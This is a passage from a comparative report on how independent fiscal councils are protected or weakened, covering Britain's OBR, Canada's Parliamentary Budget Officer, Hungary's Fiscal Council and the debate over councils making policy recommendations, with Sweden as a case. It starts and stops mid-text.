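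Haskel had been uneasy about this idea in July. He observed that the Congressional Budget Office's ten-year GDP forecast looks like a wiggly line for five years and a straight one after that. Someone has to choose the slope of the straight line, and a small difference in slope adds up over a decade. Ministers might well press the OBR over that choice, though less hard if the rules do not depend on it.

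The MPs also asked the government to make time for a parliamentary debate on the OBR's annual report on long-term fiscal risks. Hillier wanted the new Chancellor to defend the office's independence "clearly and regularly". The committee's inquiry page listed no government response on 1 October, just over a week after publication.

Healey's first Budget indirectly indicated his attitude. He presented the OBR's lower headroom figure as his own baseline and said that Britain could "beat the forecasts again". A Chancellor can disagree with the OBR in this way without interfering with it. A week later, the OBR told MPs that much of the Budget lacked enough detail for an accurate assessment (Brusnahan, 2026, *OBR*). Neither the access right nor the fiscal lock can do much about that. The OBR can demand any relevant information the government holds, but not policy details that ministers have yet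 to work out.

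## Canada's Parliamentary Budget Officer

Canada has run its fiscal council, the Parliamentary Budget Officer (PBO), under two different laws. From 2006 to 2017 the PBO worked inside the Library of Parliament, and the government could dismiss the officer at will. Since 2017 the PBO has been an independent officer of Parliament with a seven-year term, a separate budget and a wider right to information. The change allows a before-and-after comparison within one parliamentary system, but differences between the two periods may also reflect the party in power, because the Conservatives governed for most of the first and the Liberals have governed throughout the second. All sums in this section are in Canadian dollars.

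### An officer of the Library

Parliament struggled to scrutinise budgets in the years before 2006. According to the OECD's 2026 review of the office, government forecasts repeatedly underestimated surpluses and large programmes ran over budget. Stephen Harper's Conservative government created the post of Parliamentary Budget Officer through the Federal Accountability Act of December 2006.

The Government of Canada's *Parliament of Canada Act* (2006) originally made the PBO "an officer of the Library of Parliament" who served "during pleasure" for a renewable term of up to five years. The Governor in Council, in practice the cabinet, appointed the PBO and set the pay. It could choose from three names that a committee under the Parliamentary Librarian submitted in confidence, but did not have to, and neither chamber voted on the choice.

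The PBO had no separate line in the government's spending plans. Its funding came out of the Library's overall allocation, which the OECD says left it vulnerable to delays and reductions. The PBO also depended on the Library for staff.

### Kevin Page's budget

Kevin Page, an economist and career civil servant, became the first PBO in March 2008. That October, during an election campaign, he estimated that the military mission in Afghanistan could cost up to $18.1 billion by 2011, far more than the government had acknowledged. In November he forecast a budget deficit, days before the finance minister projected small surpluses. By January 2009 the government expected a deficit of about $34 billion for the coming year.

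Page had planned on a budget of about $2.8 million for 2009–10, but the Library limited him to roughly $1.8 million. Its managers also objected to his publishing reports himself, since the Library normally gives MPs confidential advice. In June 2009 a joint committee of MPs and senators supported the full $2.8 million, on condition that Page work within the Library's structure. The office later received the full amount.

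There is no good evidence that ministers ordered the squeeze on the PBO's budget. They did not need to, because the law had put that budget under managers who had their own quarrel with Page. In IFSD's *New PBO Nomination*, a discussion between Page and two former colleagues, one participant recalled "a lot of distrust to overcome" in those years. The government never used its power to dismiss Page, who served his full five years.

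### The Federal Court case

Page's last big dispute was over data on the cuts planned in the 2012 budget, which were to reduce departments' spending by about $5.2 billion a year and eliminate some 19,000 jobs. He asked departments how they would make the cuts and how the cuts would affect services, and many did not give him the details. The 2006 law entitled him to "financial or economic data", which left room to argue that plans for staffing and services fell outside his mandate. It also gave him no procedure to follow if a department refused.

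Thomas Mulcair, the opposition leader, then asked Page to analyse whether the savings were achievable. In November 2012 Page asked the Federal Court to rule on whether his mandate covered that work and the data it required. The Speakers of the two chambers argued that Parliament, not the court, should decide the question.

Justice Sean Harrington decided the case, *Page v. Mulcair*, on 22 April 2013. He rejected the Speakers' argument and held that a court could interpret the PBO's statutory mandate. In his view Parliament had created the post partly to protect individual members from the will of the majority, and a majority that wanted to narrow the mandate had to change the law. But he dismissed the application, because no department had yet refused a request made for Mulcair's study and the questions were therefore hypothetical.

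Page won the argument about jurisdiction but got no data. The ruling came four weeks after his term ended. It left a later PBO free to return to court over a specific refusal, but a five-month case is of little use to MPs who have to vote on spending in the meantime.

### What changed in 2017

Justin Trudeau's Liberal government rewrote these provisions in 2017. The table compares the original rules with the current ones, which are in the *Parliament of Canada Act* (1985) as amended.

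| Subject | From 2006 | Since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Officer of the Library of Parliament | Independent officer of Parliament, in full control of the office |
| Appointment | Cabinet decides, with an optional list of three names | Cabinet decides after consulting party leaders, and both chambers must approve |
| Qualifications | None | Demonstrated experience and expertise in federal or provincial budgeting |
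| Term | Up to five years, renewable | Seven years, renewable up to a total of 14 |
| Removal | At will, by the cabinet | For cause, by the cabinet at the formal request of both chambers |
| Budget | Part of the Library's allocation | A separate line, which both Speakers must approve |
| Access right | Financial or economic data | Any information a department controls that the mandate requires, with five exceptions |
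| After a refusal | No procedure | The PBO can notify the Speakers or a parliamentary committee |

Dismissal now requires cause and separate decisions by the cabinet, the House of Commons and the Senate. The section does not define "cause", so a government that controlled both chambers could interpret it broadly, though it would have to do so on the public record.

The appointment process protects the officer's independence less than it appears to. The cabinet must consult the other parties' leaders but does not need their agreement, and its nominee needs only a simple majority in each chamber.

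The PBO's budget no longer goes through the Library of Parliament. The PBO prepares an estimate each year and sends it to the Speakers. If both approve, it goes to the President of the Treasury Board, the minister responsible for departments' spending, who presents it to the House with the government's own estimates. The law guarantees no minimum budget, but the OECD puts the office's budget at $7.87 million and its staff at about 40, both more than double the levels before the reform.

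### Spending cuts again, in 2025

The new access right was tested much as Page's had been. The government of Mark Carney, prime minister since 2025, announced a Comprehensive Expenditure Review aimed at cutting about $60 billion of spending, and the PBO's office asked departments for details. In its report on its activities for 2025–26, the office stated that five departments missed its November 2025 deadline and that it could not analyse the review in time (Parliamentary Budget Officer, 2026).

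The office formally notified both Speakers, who put the notice before their chambers. Its officials then appeared before the Commons committee on government operations, and the departments eventually handed over the information. A similar request in 2012 had ended in a lawsuit that produced no data. The procedure added in 2017 carries no penalty, but it gave MPs a formal notice of non-compliance to act on. It probably helped that a Conservative, Kelly McCauley, chaired the committee. A notice might achieve less in a parliament where government members ran every committee.

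That dispute was the most visible part of a wider problem. In 2025–26 the office sent 102 requests for information to departments and state-owned companies. It received 72 full answers and 15 partial ones. Seven requests sought information that was unavailable or could not be disclosed, and eight got no response.

The exceptions also exclude a lot of useful material. They cover personal information, legally privileged documents, cabinet confidences, anything that another federal statute specifically withholds from the PBO, and anything protected by the secrecy provisions listed in the Access to Information Act. Those provisions include the Income Tax Act's protection of taxpayers' records, so the PBO cannot demand the individual tax data that would make its estimates of tax changes more accurate. The United States removed a comparable obstacle for the Congressional Budget Office in 2024.

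### The end of Giroux's term

Yves Giroux, PBO since September 2018, was eligible for a second term, and MPs and senators began to campaign for one. In the summer of 2025 the Senate's finance committee unanimously passed a non-binding motion urging the government to reappoint him. A Commons committee passed a similar motion, also non-binding, over the objections of Liberal members, who called it "highly inappropriate" (Policy Options, 2025).

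Giroux's term ended on 2 September 2025. He learned by telephone on his last day that the government would not renew it. About 24 hours before that call, officials had asked Jason Jacques, a senior official in the office, to take over for six months. Jacques described both conversations to MPs in the House of Commons' *Standing Committee on Government Operations and Estimates* (2026).

The government could choose the interim officer on its own because the 2017 safeguards cover only permanent appointments. When the post is vacant, the cabinet "may appoint any person" for up to six months without consulting party leaders or seeking either chamber's approval. The law does not limit the number of consecutive interim terms.

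The way the government had appointed Jacques hurt him before he had published anything. MPs and their staff asked him how well he knew Carney, whether he belonged to the Liberal Party and whether he had given it money. He told the committee that the appointment process "created a perception of partisanship very quickly out of the gate". In The Hill Times article *'It's not right'*, he called for a law requiring other parties to approve interim heads too.

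### The dispute over Jacques

Within weeks of his appointment, Jacques called the federal government's finances "unsustainable". The Conservatives wanted him in the job permanently. They claimed the Liberals would use his interim title to keep him on a "short leash" and fire him if they disliked his conclusions, according to The Canadian Press's *OECD criticizes Ottawa over 'persistent delays' in appointing new budget officer* (2026).

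His conduct does not suggest that insecure tenure made him timid. He openly wanted the permanent post, which the cabinet would fill, yet his office reported five departments to the Speakers and estimated the government's chance of meeting one of its main deficit targets at about 7.5%. But the House of Commons record for autumn 2025 shows that he also turned down many interviews and planned to cut the office's budget by 5%. He said the office wanted to concentrate on serving parliamentarians and on the technical content of its work. That explanation is reasonable, but it does not rule out caution as a motive.

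The government advertised the permanent job in November, two months after Giroux had left. The end date of his term had been known for seven years, although a general election in April 2025 had shortened the time available. Also in November, the government operations committee passed a motion by Kelly Block, a Conservative, asking for candidates to appear before one of its subcommittees. The Prime Minister's Office replied that it did not consider itself bound by the motion and that applicants were entitled to confidentiality.

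### Seven weeks without a budget officer

Jacques's six-month term expired at 5 p.m. on 2 March 2026 with no successor in place. A vacancy matters much more in Canada than in Britain or the United States because the Canadian statute gives the powers to the PBO personally, not to the office. Without a permanent or interim PBO, staff could continue work they had already accepted, but they could not publish a report, take a new request from an MP or require information from a department. By contrast, the OBR kept forecasting through a long vacancy, and an acting director can run the Congressional Budget Office.

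The timing was bad because the government had published its main spending estimates on 26 February and departments' plans were due within two weeks. CJME reported that a spokesman for the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the cabinet, said the budget office's work continued under its senior leadership. The work did continue, but the senior leadership had no legal power to share it with anyone.

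The cabinet could have prevented the gap by appointing Jacques or someone else for another six months, which required no vote. It has not explained why it didn't. It may have been trying to silence the office, or it may just have been slow; it named its candidate later in March. In effect, a government can stop the PBO from publishing without dismissing anyone, cutting the budget or breaking a rule that carries a penalty.

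The candidate was Annette Ryan, deputy director of Canada's financial intelligence agency and a civil servant for more than 30 years. *MPs approve Annette Ryan as the next Parliamentary Budget Officer* (Morrison, 2026) reported that the Commons approved her on 21 April by 164 votes to 153, with the Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois against. The Conservatives had said they would vote no because they wanted Jacques, even though MPs had asked him in September whether he was a Liberal.

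Ryan took office the next day, 232 days after Giroux's term ended. She had promised to make the implications of spending decisions clear but to leave the "stark language" to parliamentarians. She still questioned the government's promise to spend less and invest more, as The Canadian Press reported that November in *Federal government spending up $331.6 billion under Carney, budget watchdog says* (2026).

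### The OECD's review

On his first day as interim head, Jacques had asked the OECD to review the office, its first external evaluation since 2006. Scherie Nicol led a team that included the head of Ontario's fiscal council, the first head of its counterpart in the Australian state of Victoria, and an economist from the Dutch bureau. They assessed the office against the OECD Principles and interviewed MPs, officials and former budget officers.

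In a review published on 23 February 2026, the OECD found the office strongly aligned with the Principles and called it non-partisan, credible and effective. Canada ranked first among member countries on the Fiscal Advocacy Index. The office lost the legal ability to publish a week after the review appeared.

The review did warn about that weakness. Its first recommendation was that Parliament amend the law in three ways:

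- set clear arrangements for making appointments on time
- end reappointment
- require cross-party backing for interim heads

The OECD warns that the possibility of reappointment can tempt a PBO to soften the analysis. In Giroux's case, it also meant that committees that used his reports were lobbying the government about his future while he was still assessing its budgets. A ban on reappointment would have prevented Canada from keeping a PBO whom senators of all parties wanted, which is a real loss. But the government did not reappoint him anyway, and under a single-term rule everyone would have known from 2018 that it needed a successor by September 2025.

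The OECD recommended that the PBO have a legal right to individual tax data and standing information-sharing agreements with the main departments. Such agreements already operate during election campaigns, when the PBO costs parties' proposals. The office completed 92 costings in the 35 days before the 2025 election, and Jacques told MPs that information flowed freely under the agreements. Outside campaigns, the office relies mostly on informal arrangements, which a department can neglect when the subject is awkward.

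The OECD found that the office's resources were increasingly stretched and that analysts had less time to maintain their models. It advised the office to decline more requests outside its mandate, improve its productivity, and formalise its quality checks and communications, but did not include more funding among its five priorities. Jacques agreed that the office did not need extra funding to carry out the recommendations.

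He did want Parliament to make one further change to the law, giving the mandate to the office itself so that work could continue between one head and the next. *The clock is ticking for Ottawa* (Lord, 2026) reported this on the day his term expired. Of all the proposals, this one would do most to limit the damage from a late appointment, because an office with its own powers could publish while it waited for politicians to act. Deadlines and cross-party votes would still depend on politicians acting in time.

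## Hungary's Fiscal Council

In December 2010, Hungary's parliament took away its fiscal council's money, staff and forecasting work, and replaced members who were less than two years into nine-year terms. This went much further than what happened in Canada, where the budget officer lost the power to publish for seven weeks because the cabinet let the post fall vacant. The most detailed account of the Hungarian changes is a 2011 article in an OECD journal by György Kopits, who chaired the council and so was hardly a neutral witness.

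### The council of 2009 and 2010

Hungary's deficit peaked at nearly 10% of GDP in 2006, the highest in the EU. In October 2008 the country lost access to bond markets and turned to the IMF and the EU for a rescue loan. A month later, as part of the loan programme, parliament passed the Fiscal Responsibility Law, which created the council. Fidesz, the main opposition party, did not support it.

The President of the Republic, the governor of the central bank and the head of the State Audit Office nominated the council's three members, and parliament elected them by simple majority. Candidates could not have been active in a party or held political office in the previous four years. Members served a single nine-year term, longer than two parliamentary terms, and parliament could dismiss them only for cause. Parliament elected the first three members unanimously, although Fidesz's MPs had opposed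 the law.

Public bodies had to give the council any data it needed, including confidential data, within two weeks. The Congressional Budget Office still has no such deadline. The council's weak point was its budget, which parliament set every year.

AP's *Head of Hungary's diluted Fiscal Council resigns* reports that the council had several dozen analysts. They forecast the economy and the budget, estimated the cost of bills and checked compliance with fiscal rules. When MPs proposed about 1,400 amendments to the 2010 budget, the analysts selected about 300 and estimated their costs in three days. Most of these broke a rule against widening the deficit, and the council published its calculations for each one.

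The council could not block a budget. While parties were negotiating the law, some people wanted the council to be able to reject an unrealistic budget unless two-thirds of parliament overrode it. Others thought this power was undemocratic, and the final law did not include it.

### How parliament dismantled it

Fidesz won more than two-thirds of the seats in the spring of 2010, enough to change the constitution without any other party. Its government, under Viktor Orbán, mostly ignored the council at first, and the council was not especially hostile to the government either. That August, the council reported that the government could still meet its deficit target for the year if it strictly controlled spending, according to D&T's *Fiscal Council* (2010).

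The 2011 budget caused the break. The council complained that the government had not shown how it derived its main budget figures from its economic assumptions, as MTI's *Fiscal Council says 2011 budget lacks transparency* (2010) reported on 8 November. It also called the medium-term projections grossly optimistic because they assumed that a new flat income tax would raise growth by an implausible amount.

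A Fidesz MP then proposed cutting almost all of the council's funding, from 835 million forints to 10 million according to WordDisk's *Fiscal council of Hungary*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The heads of the Swedish, British and Dutch councils protested in the Financial Times, and more than 700 academics and public figures signed a petition. The government responded with a bill to amend the 2008 law by disbanding the council's office, changing the council's membership and narrowing its work to a broad opinion on the annual budget. The Orange Files' *The Budget Council* dates the withdrawal of funding and the dismissal of the members to December.

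The law protected the council's members against dismissal without cause, but parliament did not have to accuse them of anything because it rewrote the law that created their posts. Kopits had no analysts left to lead, but accounts of his departure differ. AP reports that he resigned with effect from 8 February, citing an "evident cessation of trust" in him, while his article describes the council's dismissal as "without cause".

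The government's official reason was to save money. The council cost about $4 million a year at the exchange rate WordDisk uses. Saving money could explain a smaller office, but not why the government also replaced the members and stopped the council from assessing other bills. The Hungarian government's *The black holes of the 2010 budget* hints at another complaint. It criticizes the previous parliament for approving an unrealistic deficit target and, in the same passage, mentions the council and the size of its budget.

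The timing suggests retaliation for the November criticism. But Kopits also describes the government as suspicious of every institution it had inherited, so it might have dismantled a less critical council too. He points out that Hungary's borrowing costs rose in late 2010, while those of Britain, which had just created the OBR, fell relative to other countries'. That comparison is weak evidence about the council, because the Hungarian government was also taking over private pension funds and imposing special taxes on selected industries.

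### A veto without forecasters

The government kept a body called the Fiscal Council, but it had little in common with the first one.

| | First council, 2009–10 | Successor, from 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three experts whom parliament elected | A chair whom the President of the Republic appoints, the central bank governor and the head of the State Audit Office |
| Term | Nine years, not renewable | Six years for the chair; the other two sit by virtue of their main posts |
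| Staff | Several dozen analysts | No technical staff at first |
| Main work | Forecasts, cost estimates for bills, checks on fiscal rules | Opinions on the budget |
| Power to block a budget | None | Yes, under the 2011 constitution |

Fidesz's new constitution barred parliament from adopting a budget without the council's prior consent. László Domokos, who sat on the new council as head of the State Audit Office, defended the reforms in *Credibility and Flexibility*, arguing that Hungary needed wider powers and the possibility of sanctions, not more institutions. This is a serious argument, since parliament had passed the 2010 budget with breaches of the law that the first council had repeatedly pointed out.

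Yet the successor never refused its consent, according to Portfolio's *Itt a Költségvetési Tanács ítélete a jövő évi büdzséről!* (2026). The design of the veto suggests that the threat of refusal was not enough to keep budgets within the rules, although the lack of refusals could mean that it was.

The council could refuse consent only if a budget broke the constitution's debt rule. While public debt is above 50% of GDP, a budget must provide for a lower ratio, and whether it does so depends heavily on the growth forecast. For example, a country with a GDP of 1,000 billion crowns and debt of 750 billion, or 75%, might plan to borrow another 45 billion. If the government forecasts that GDP will grow by 8% in cash terms, debt falls to 73.6% of GDP and the budget meets the rule. If GDP grows by only 4%, the same borrowing raises debt to 76.4%. To refuse consent, the council would have to reject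 the government's forecast, which is the kind of work the disbanded office used to do.

The successor council has said that it relies on forecasts from the central bank, research institutes and market analysts, as well as the audit office's findings. The central bank has many economists, so a lack of expertise cannot be the whole explanation. The council's members were also closer to the government. Kopits notes that the parliamentary majority had filled the presidencies of the Republic and the State Audit Office with its own MPs, and that the new council's first chair had close ties to Fidesz. A later appointment raised the same problem. In October 2024 Mihály Varga, then finance minister, sent the council the draft 2025 budget (Hungarian Fiscal Council, *Resolution No. 6 on the draft budget of 2025*, 2024). By April 2026 he was governor of the central bank, a post that carries a seat on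 the council (444, *Varga Mihály*, 2026).

The veto also applied only until the final vote. Parliament passed the 2026 budget in June 2025 with a planned deficit of 4,218 billion forints. The government later raised the figure by 1,227 billion without going back to parliament, according to Népszava's *Jön a vad osztogatás, az Orbán-kormánynak látszólag már terve sincs* (2026). The budget had assumed growth of 4.1% and a deficit of 3.7% of GDP. After the change of government in 2026, the new finance minister said the deficit had been heading for 8.3%. According to Origo's *A családokat is érzékenyen érintheti a költségvetési kiigazítás* (2026), this figure was one of the ministry's own scenarios. The European Commission's May forecast of 6.2% is better evidence, and it was also far above the plan.

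Gábor Horváth, who has chaired the successor council since January 2024, says it raised concerns about the 2026 budget (Infostart's *Költségvetési Tanács*, 2026), but the budget could not have passed without its consent. A council with a veto must either approve a whole budget or block it, and blocking it is a drastic step for an unelected body. The first council could publish an awkward estimate of a single amendment without blocking anything.

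### The reform of 2026

Péter Magyar's Tisza party won a two-thirds majority in April 2026. On 13 July parliament amended the constitution to remove the requirement for the council's consent. The government argued that an elected parliament should be responsible for the budget without needing permission from an unelected body. Nikoletta Boda, a state secretary at the finance ministry, called the veto an "empty formality". She said that governments under the old system had passed budgets in the spring that appeared to obey the debt rule, then overshot their deficit targets without consequence.

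Opposition parties objected, and János Bencsik of Fidesz warned that Tisza could now pass a budget that increased the debt (Infostart's *Eltörlik a Költségvetési Tanács vétójogát*, 2026). The debt rule remains in the constitution, but the council can no longer stop parliament from breaking it. Horváth thought it right for parliament to bear the political responsibility, and said that losing the veto would not change the council's methods or room for manoeuvre (Infostart's *Horváth Gábor*, 2026).

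The council gained some protection for its funding. From 2027 it will have its own line in the budget instead of having to negotiate with parliament's administration. The government must also submit budgets in October instead of the spring, which gives the council more recent data to judge them by. Mfor's *Kiderültek a részletek, így szakítanának Kármán Andrásék az Orbán-kormányok hagyományával* reports that the bill was meant to fulfil promises Hungary made to receive EU recovery funds. The reported changes do not restore the forecasting office, the costing of bills or the nine-year terms.

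In its first opinion on a full-year budget under the new rules, the council raised no fundamental objection to the 2027 budget, which aims to cut the deficit from 7.5% of GDP to 4.9%. It found that the debt ratio would fall from 77.5% to 77.2%. However, it warned that a budget reserve of only one million forints, which the government could overspend without limit, could put both the deficit target and the debt rule at risk.

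### Could stronger law have saved the first council?

The nine-year term protected members from dismissal only while the 2008 law remained unchanged. A simple majority in parliament had been enough to create the council, and it was enough to change the law. The British and Canadian parliaments could replace the leaders of their fiscal councils in the same way. Fixed terms in ordinary law still have some value, because a government has to legislate openly to override them. In Hungary, this gave critics a few weeks to protest, but they did not change the outcome.

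How well constitutional status protects an institution depends on how hard it is to assemble a majority that can amend the constitution. Putting the terms in the constitution would have helped against a government with 55% of the seats, but Fidesz had over two-thirds. When the Constitutional Court struck down a punitive tax on severance pay, parliament restricted the court's powers over fiscal matters, even though the court had a firm place in the constitution. Tisza's majority has since amended the constitution within three weeks of the government publishing the draft on 22 June 2026. The government allowed five days for comments, which the Magyar Helsinki Bizottság (2026), a human rights group, called extremely short. The same vote ended the term of the head of state, Tamás Sulyok, within five days, as Zádori reported in *Megszavazták az Alaptörvény-módosítást, benne Sulyok Tamás és Polt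 Péter eltávolításával* (2026).

EU law may offer better protection, because no national majority can rewrite it alone. Kopits thought that probably only binding EU criteria for independence could have stopped the government. The same government also tried to oust the governor of the central bank, who, unlike the council, had treaty protection. It failed because the European Central Bank objected that removing him would breach the Maastricht Treaty.

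The EU rules adopted since then are weaker than that treaty protection. A 99% budget cut would clearly breach them, but they do not protect members' terms. Enforcement is also slow. The Hungarian government disabled the council less than two months after the November criticism, and by the time a court had ruled on an infringement, the analysts would have found other jobs. The rules would probably have made the government hesitate or leave the council a modest budget, but they might not have kept its members in office.

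Kopits argues that a council should grow out of political agreement at home rather than outside pressure, because citizens and politicians will otherwise treat it as a foreign imposition. Hungary's council began as part of a loan programme, under a law that the next governing party had refused to support. Eighteen multi-party meetings over nearly a year had produced little agreement before the financial crisis forced a decision.

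## The rule against making policy recommendations

Many fiscal councils estimate what policies will do but do not say which ones the government should adopt. They follow this rule to try to avoid political conflicts like the one in Hungary, where parliament broke up the country's first fiscal council after it had criticised a budget. The Congressional Budget Office chose the rule for itself, and Britain imposes a stricter version on the OBR. Sweden's Fiscal Policy Council has no such rule, and in 2009 it told its government to spend more.

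### One tax cut described three ways

In the earlier example, a country had a GDP of 1,000 billion crowns and a deficit ceiling of 3% of GDP. Its government wanted an income tax cut that the fiscal council expected to cost 6 billion crowns a year. The council could write any of the following.

| Type of statement | What the council writes |
|---|---|
| Estimate | The tax cut will cost 6 billion crowns a year and bring the deficit to 32 billion, or 3.2% of GDP. |
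| Assessment against a stated rule | The deficit will be 2 billion above the government's ceiling. |
| Recommendation | The government should make the tax cut a third smaller. |

The estimate depends on how taxpayers behave, and the assessment only compares it with a ceiling that politicians chose. To recommend a smaller tax cut, the council must also make two judgements that economics cannot settle: that the ceiling matters more than the full tax cut, and that taxpayers should give something up rather than, say, people who rely on public services.

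When a fiscal rule is vague, an assessment can amount to a recommendation. If a government promises only that its budget will suit the state of the economy, a council that finds the budget too tight has more or less recommended a looser one. Some councils are cautious even about numerical limits. Laura van Geest, a former head of the Dutch bureau, gave an example in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). If the spending ceiling is 200 and the bureau forecasts 202, it publishes the figure and leaves a separate body, the State Council, to say whether the excess is acceptable.

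### A custom, a legal bar and no bar

Alice Rivlin, the CBO's first director, insisted that the office would not tell Congress what to do. In Brookings' *Testimony on oversight of the Congressional Budget Office*, she called this her most important contribution to its non-partisan credibility. If members asked, the office would offer a range of options and estimate the cost and likely consequences of each. In February 2025, the CBO still said it made no policy recommendations.

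The law does not appear to require this restraint. The duties listed in *Duties and functions*, Justia's copy of the relevant section, are mostly to supply committees with information, which neither requires nor rules out recommendations. Another passage, published by GovInfo, requires a report on alternative ways of dividing federal spending, including how they would meet "major national needs". A director who wanted to give advice could probably have treated that as permission. A future director could therefore drop the custom, though either chamber could dismiss the director for it.

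Britain's restrictions are in two documents. Under section 5 of the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*, the OBR must have regard to the government's policies and "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be". The section does not mention recommendations. The ban on opinions is in HM Treasury's *Charter for Budget Responsibility* (2026), under which the OBR "should not provide normative commentary on the particular merits of government policies". In *Has the OBR experiment been worthwhile?*, Chote (2024) attributes both restrictions to Parliament. But the Treasury drafts the Charter and can propose new guidance to the OBR without amending the Act, provided it publishes a draft at least 28 days before presenting the guidance to Parliament.

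Section 5 restricts the OBR more than neutrality requires. An estimate of the cost of an opposition party's tax plan contains no opinion about the plan, and the CBO produces such estimates for both parties in Congress, but the OBR cannot. The OBR can examine how an ageing population would affect the public finances, but not how much a higher pension age would save unless the government has adopted that policy. In practice, this also means that ministers do not face an official comparison between their own plans and cheaper ones.

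The OBR says costing opposition manifestos would need a change in the law, which a Treasury review advised against in 2015. Van Geest's later review of the OBR also advised against it, because the people she consulted feared the work would make the office look partisan. Former CBO director Douglas Elmendorf was also sceptical. The CBO scores bills with exact wording, while campaign promises leave gaps that an estimator would have to fill.

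Sweden's council is neither banned from making recommendations nor explicitly required to make them. *The Swedish Fiscal Policy Council* (Calmfors, 2012), written by its first chair, describes its rules and early years. The council must evaluate whether the government is meeting its objectives, but its statutes don't specify whether it should judge only past decisions. The council decided that it could also comment on new proposals, and it sometimes suggests alternatives.

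Calmfors thinks the Swedish council helped inspire several others, including Ireland's Fiscal Advisory Council. The Irish council has a mandate to assess the government's forecasts and overall budgetary stance. It can therefore call a budget imprudent without saying which tax should rise.

### The case for the rule

Elmendorf defended the rule on the grounds that elected politicians are responsible for policy. When critics told him that nobody had elected him, he agreed, and he told MPs that this was why the CBO never makes recommendations. Congressional leaders sometimes asked him whether they could do something, and he told them that they could and that the choice was theirs.

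An office that only produces estimates can also serve every party in the same way. Sweden's council found this harder because its job was to evaluate the government's policies and not the opposition's. Its reports therefore concentrated on what the government could do better. Calmfors admits that this could make the council look more critical of the government than of the opposition, even when it thought the opposition's plans were worse.

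The rule also removes an excuse for retaliation. If a council made recommendations, a minister who disliked one could say that the council had strayed into politics and present a budget cut as a way of returning it to its proper work. When the council publishes only estimates, the minister has to dispute the data or the method.

People may also trust a council's numbers less if it has a stake in the policy it is judging. If a council recommended a stimulus programme and two years later had to report that the programme had failed, the finding would embarrass the council as well as the government. Calmfors (2025), in *Sweden's approach to responsible fiscal policy*, recalls that a working party in Sweden's finance ministry wanted a second council to give advice so that the existing one could stick to evaluation, but the proposal failed. Calmfors thinks that a small country cannot staff so many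 institutions, and that the conflict is manageable as long as the council says everything in public.

The OECD Principles support the rule, but not clearly. They say councils should not have "any normative policy-making responsibilities", to avoid appearing partisan. "Normative" means concerned with what ought to happen. But making policy is different from advising on it, and the same Recommendation defines fiscal councils as bodies that provide analysis of fiscal policy "and in some cases advice". The principle clearly bars a council from setting tax rates, but it is unclear whether it also bars one from telling the finance minister that a tax cut is too large.

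### The case against it

A ban on recommendations can keep useful expertise from the public. An analyst who has spent months costing a tax break may know that a different design would achieve the same aim for half the money. An analyst at the CBO could include the cheaper design in a list of options, but one at the OBR could not even estimate its cost. The OBR also does not judge whether the government spends money efficiently. The National Audit Office does, but generally after the government has spent it.

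The Dutch bureau shares such knowledge without choosing between policies. Its *Promising policies* booklets describe the broad effects of ideas drawn from research and political debate. A party that wants more people to work can look up several tax measures that might help. Van Geest said the difficulty was to include something for every type of party. Choosing what to include is still a judgement, but a much milder one than telling the government which measure to adopt.

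Even a plain estimate involves judgements, starting with the baseline. The OBR must base its forecasts on the government's stated policy, and says its job does not include assessing whether that policy is likely to change. Suppose a government announces a fuel tax rise for three years' time, then postpones it every year. A forecast based on stated policy would keep counting revenue that never arrives, making the government appear closer to meeting its fiscal rule than it is. The OBR can describe the risk in its report, and the Charter lets it make its own judgement about whether departments will overspend. The Dutch bureau has more freedom over how it treats stated policy, according to van Geest. In either case, someone has to decide what "no change in policy" means, and that decision can favour the government even if the forecast includes no policy recommendations.

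A council that only produces estimates can still warn that debt is growing too fast, since the figures themselves may be alarming. It is much less able to warn about a policy that obeys every fiscal rule but is still a mistake. Sweden's council thought it faced such a policy when the financial crisis arrived in 2008.

### Sweden's council and the minister who created it

Anders Borg argued for a fiscal council in 2003, when he was chief economist of the Moderates, Sweden's main conservative party. He became finance minister in 2006 and set one up the following year. The Social Democrats, the Greens and the Left Party voted against it. The Left Party expected it to provide "false scientific clothing for the Government's right-wing policy".

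The council was a government agency whose members were mostly academics working part-time. It had a staff of five and spent less than €1 million a year. Its remit covered employment and growth as well as the budget, and it had to check whether the government gave sound reasons for its policies. Calmfors accepts that nobody can recommend a policy without making value judgements. The council tried to limit these by evaluating policies only against the government's own aims. For example, it concluded that cuts in unemployment benefits would probably raise employment, but did not say whether the extra jobs justified the effect on people with low incomes.

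The Swedish council's reports were favourable on the whole and found the public finances sustainable. Its most serious disagreement with the government was over the recession. In its May 2009 report, the council recommended more stimulus than the government wanted, arguing that Sweden's finances were strong enough for investors to tolerate extra borrowing. It also thought the government was overestimating its automatic stabilisers, the fall in tax revenue and rise in benefit spending that support an economy in a downturn without new policy decisions. The deficit that year was only 0.9% of GDP.

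Borg was dismayed to have created a fiscal watchdog that wanted to spend more than he did. But the government eventually gave local authorities temporary extra grants, as the council and others had recommended. It paid the 2010 grants in December 2009 to reduce the risk of breaching the 2010 spending ceiling. The council called this creative accounting, but the government ignored the criticism.

Calmfors publicly called for more stimulus in the autumn of 2008, when most of his colleagues on the council were sceptical. He thinks his statement may have helped persuade them, though one member still dissented from the 2009 report on this point. Council members can disagree about a forecast, but a recommendation gives them more to disagree about, and a chair who has already taken a side in public may find it hard to back down.

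The council and the government also argued about the government's target of a budget surplus of 1% of GDP over the business cycle. The council asked why the figure was 1% and complained that the government used five indicators to judge whether it was meeting the target. The government replied that the council should monitor compliance with targets, not the targets themselves. The council kept examining the target because its statutes contained no such limit and it could not otherwise judge whether the public finances were sustainable. A finance ministry review later drew heavily on the council's analysis.

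### The threat to its budget

Borg's public comments about the council and its chair grew more hostile. In late 2010 the council published an open letter saying that its resources did not match its remit, that universities were in effect paying for much of its work, and that it should answer to parliament instead of the government. Borg threatened to cut its funding because of what he called "its wild-grown activities".

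The press criticised Borg, and the IMF and the OECD praised the council's work. In February 2011 he changed his position and invited the opposition to discuss how to strengthen the council. An agreement that April gave it somewhat more money and won the support of the three parties that had voted against its creation. The parties also accepted, at least implicitly, that future changes to the council's remit, status or funding should have cross-party backing.

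The settlement came with new limits on the council. The new statutes made fiscal sustainability and the budget targets its primary tasks and gave less weight to the management of recessions, the subject of its biggest dispute with Borg. The government also barred the council from paying universities to release its members from part of their normal work, which limited how much they could do for the council. Control of the council's budget passed from the chair to a separate head of the secretariat, whom the government appoints. The government said this would reduce the chair's workload and keep the chair out of yearly performance discussions with the ministry. Calmfors also reports that a senior finance ministry official privately advised the council to lower its ambitions.

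### Whether recommending invites cuts

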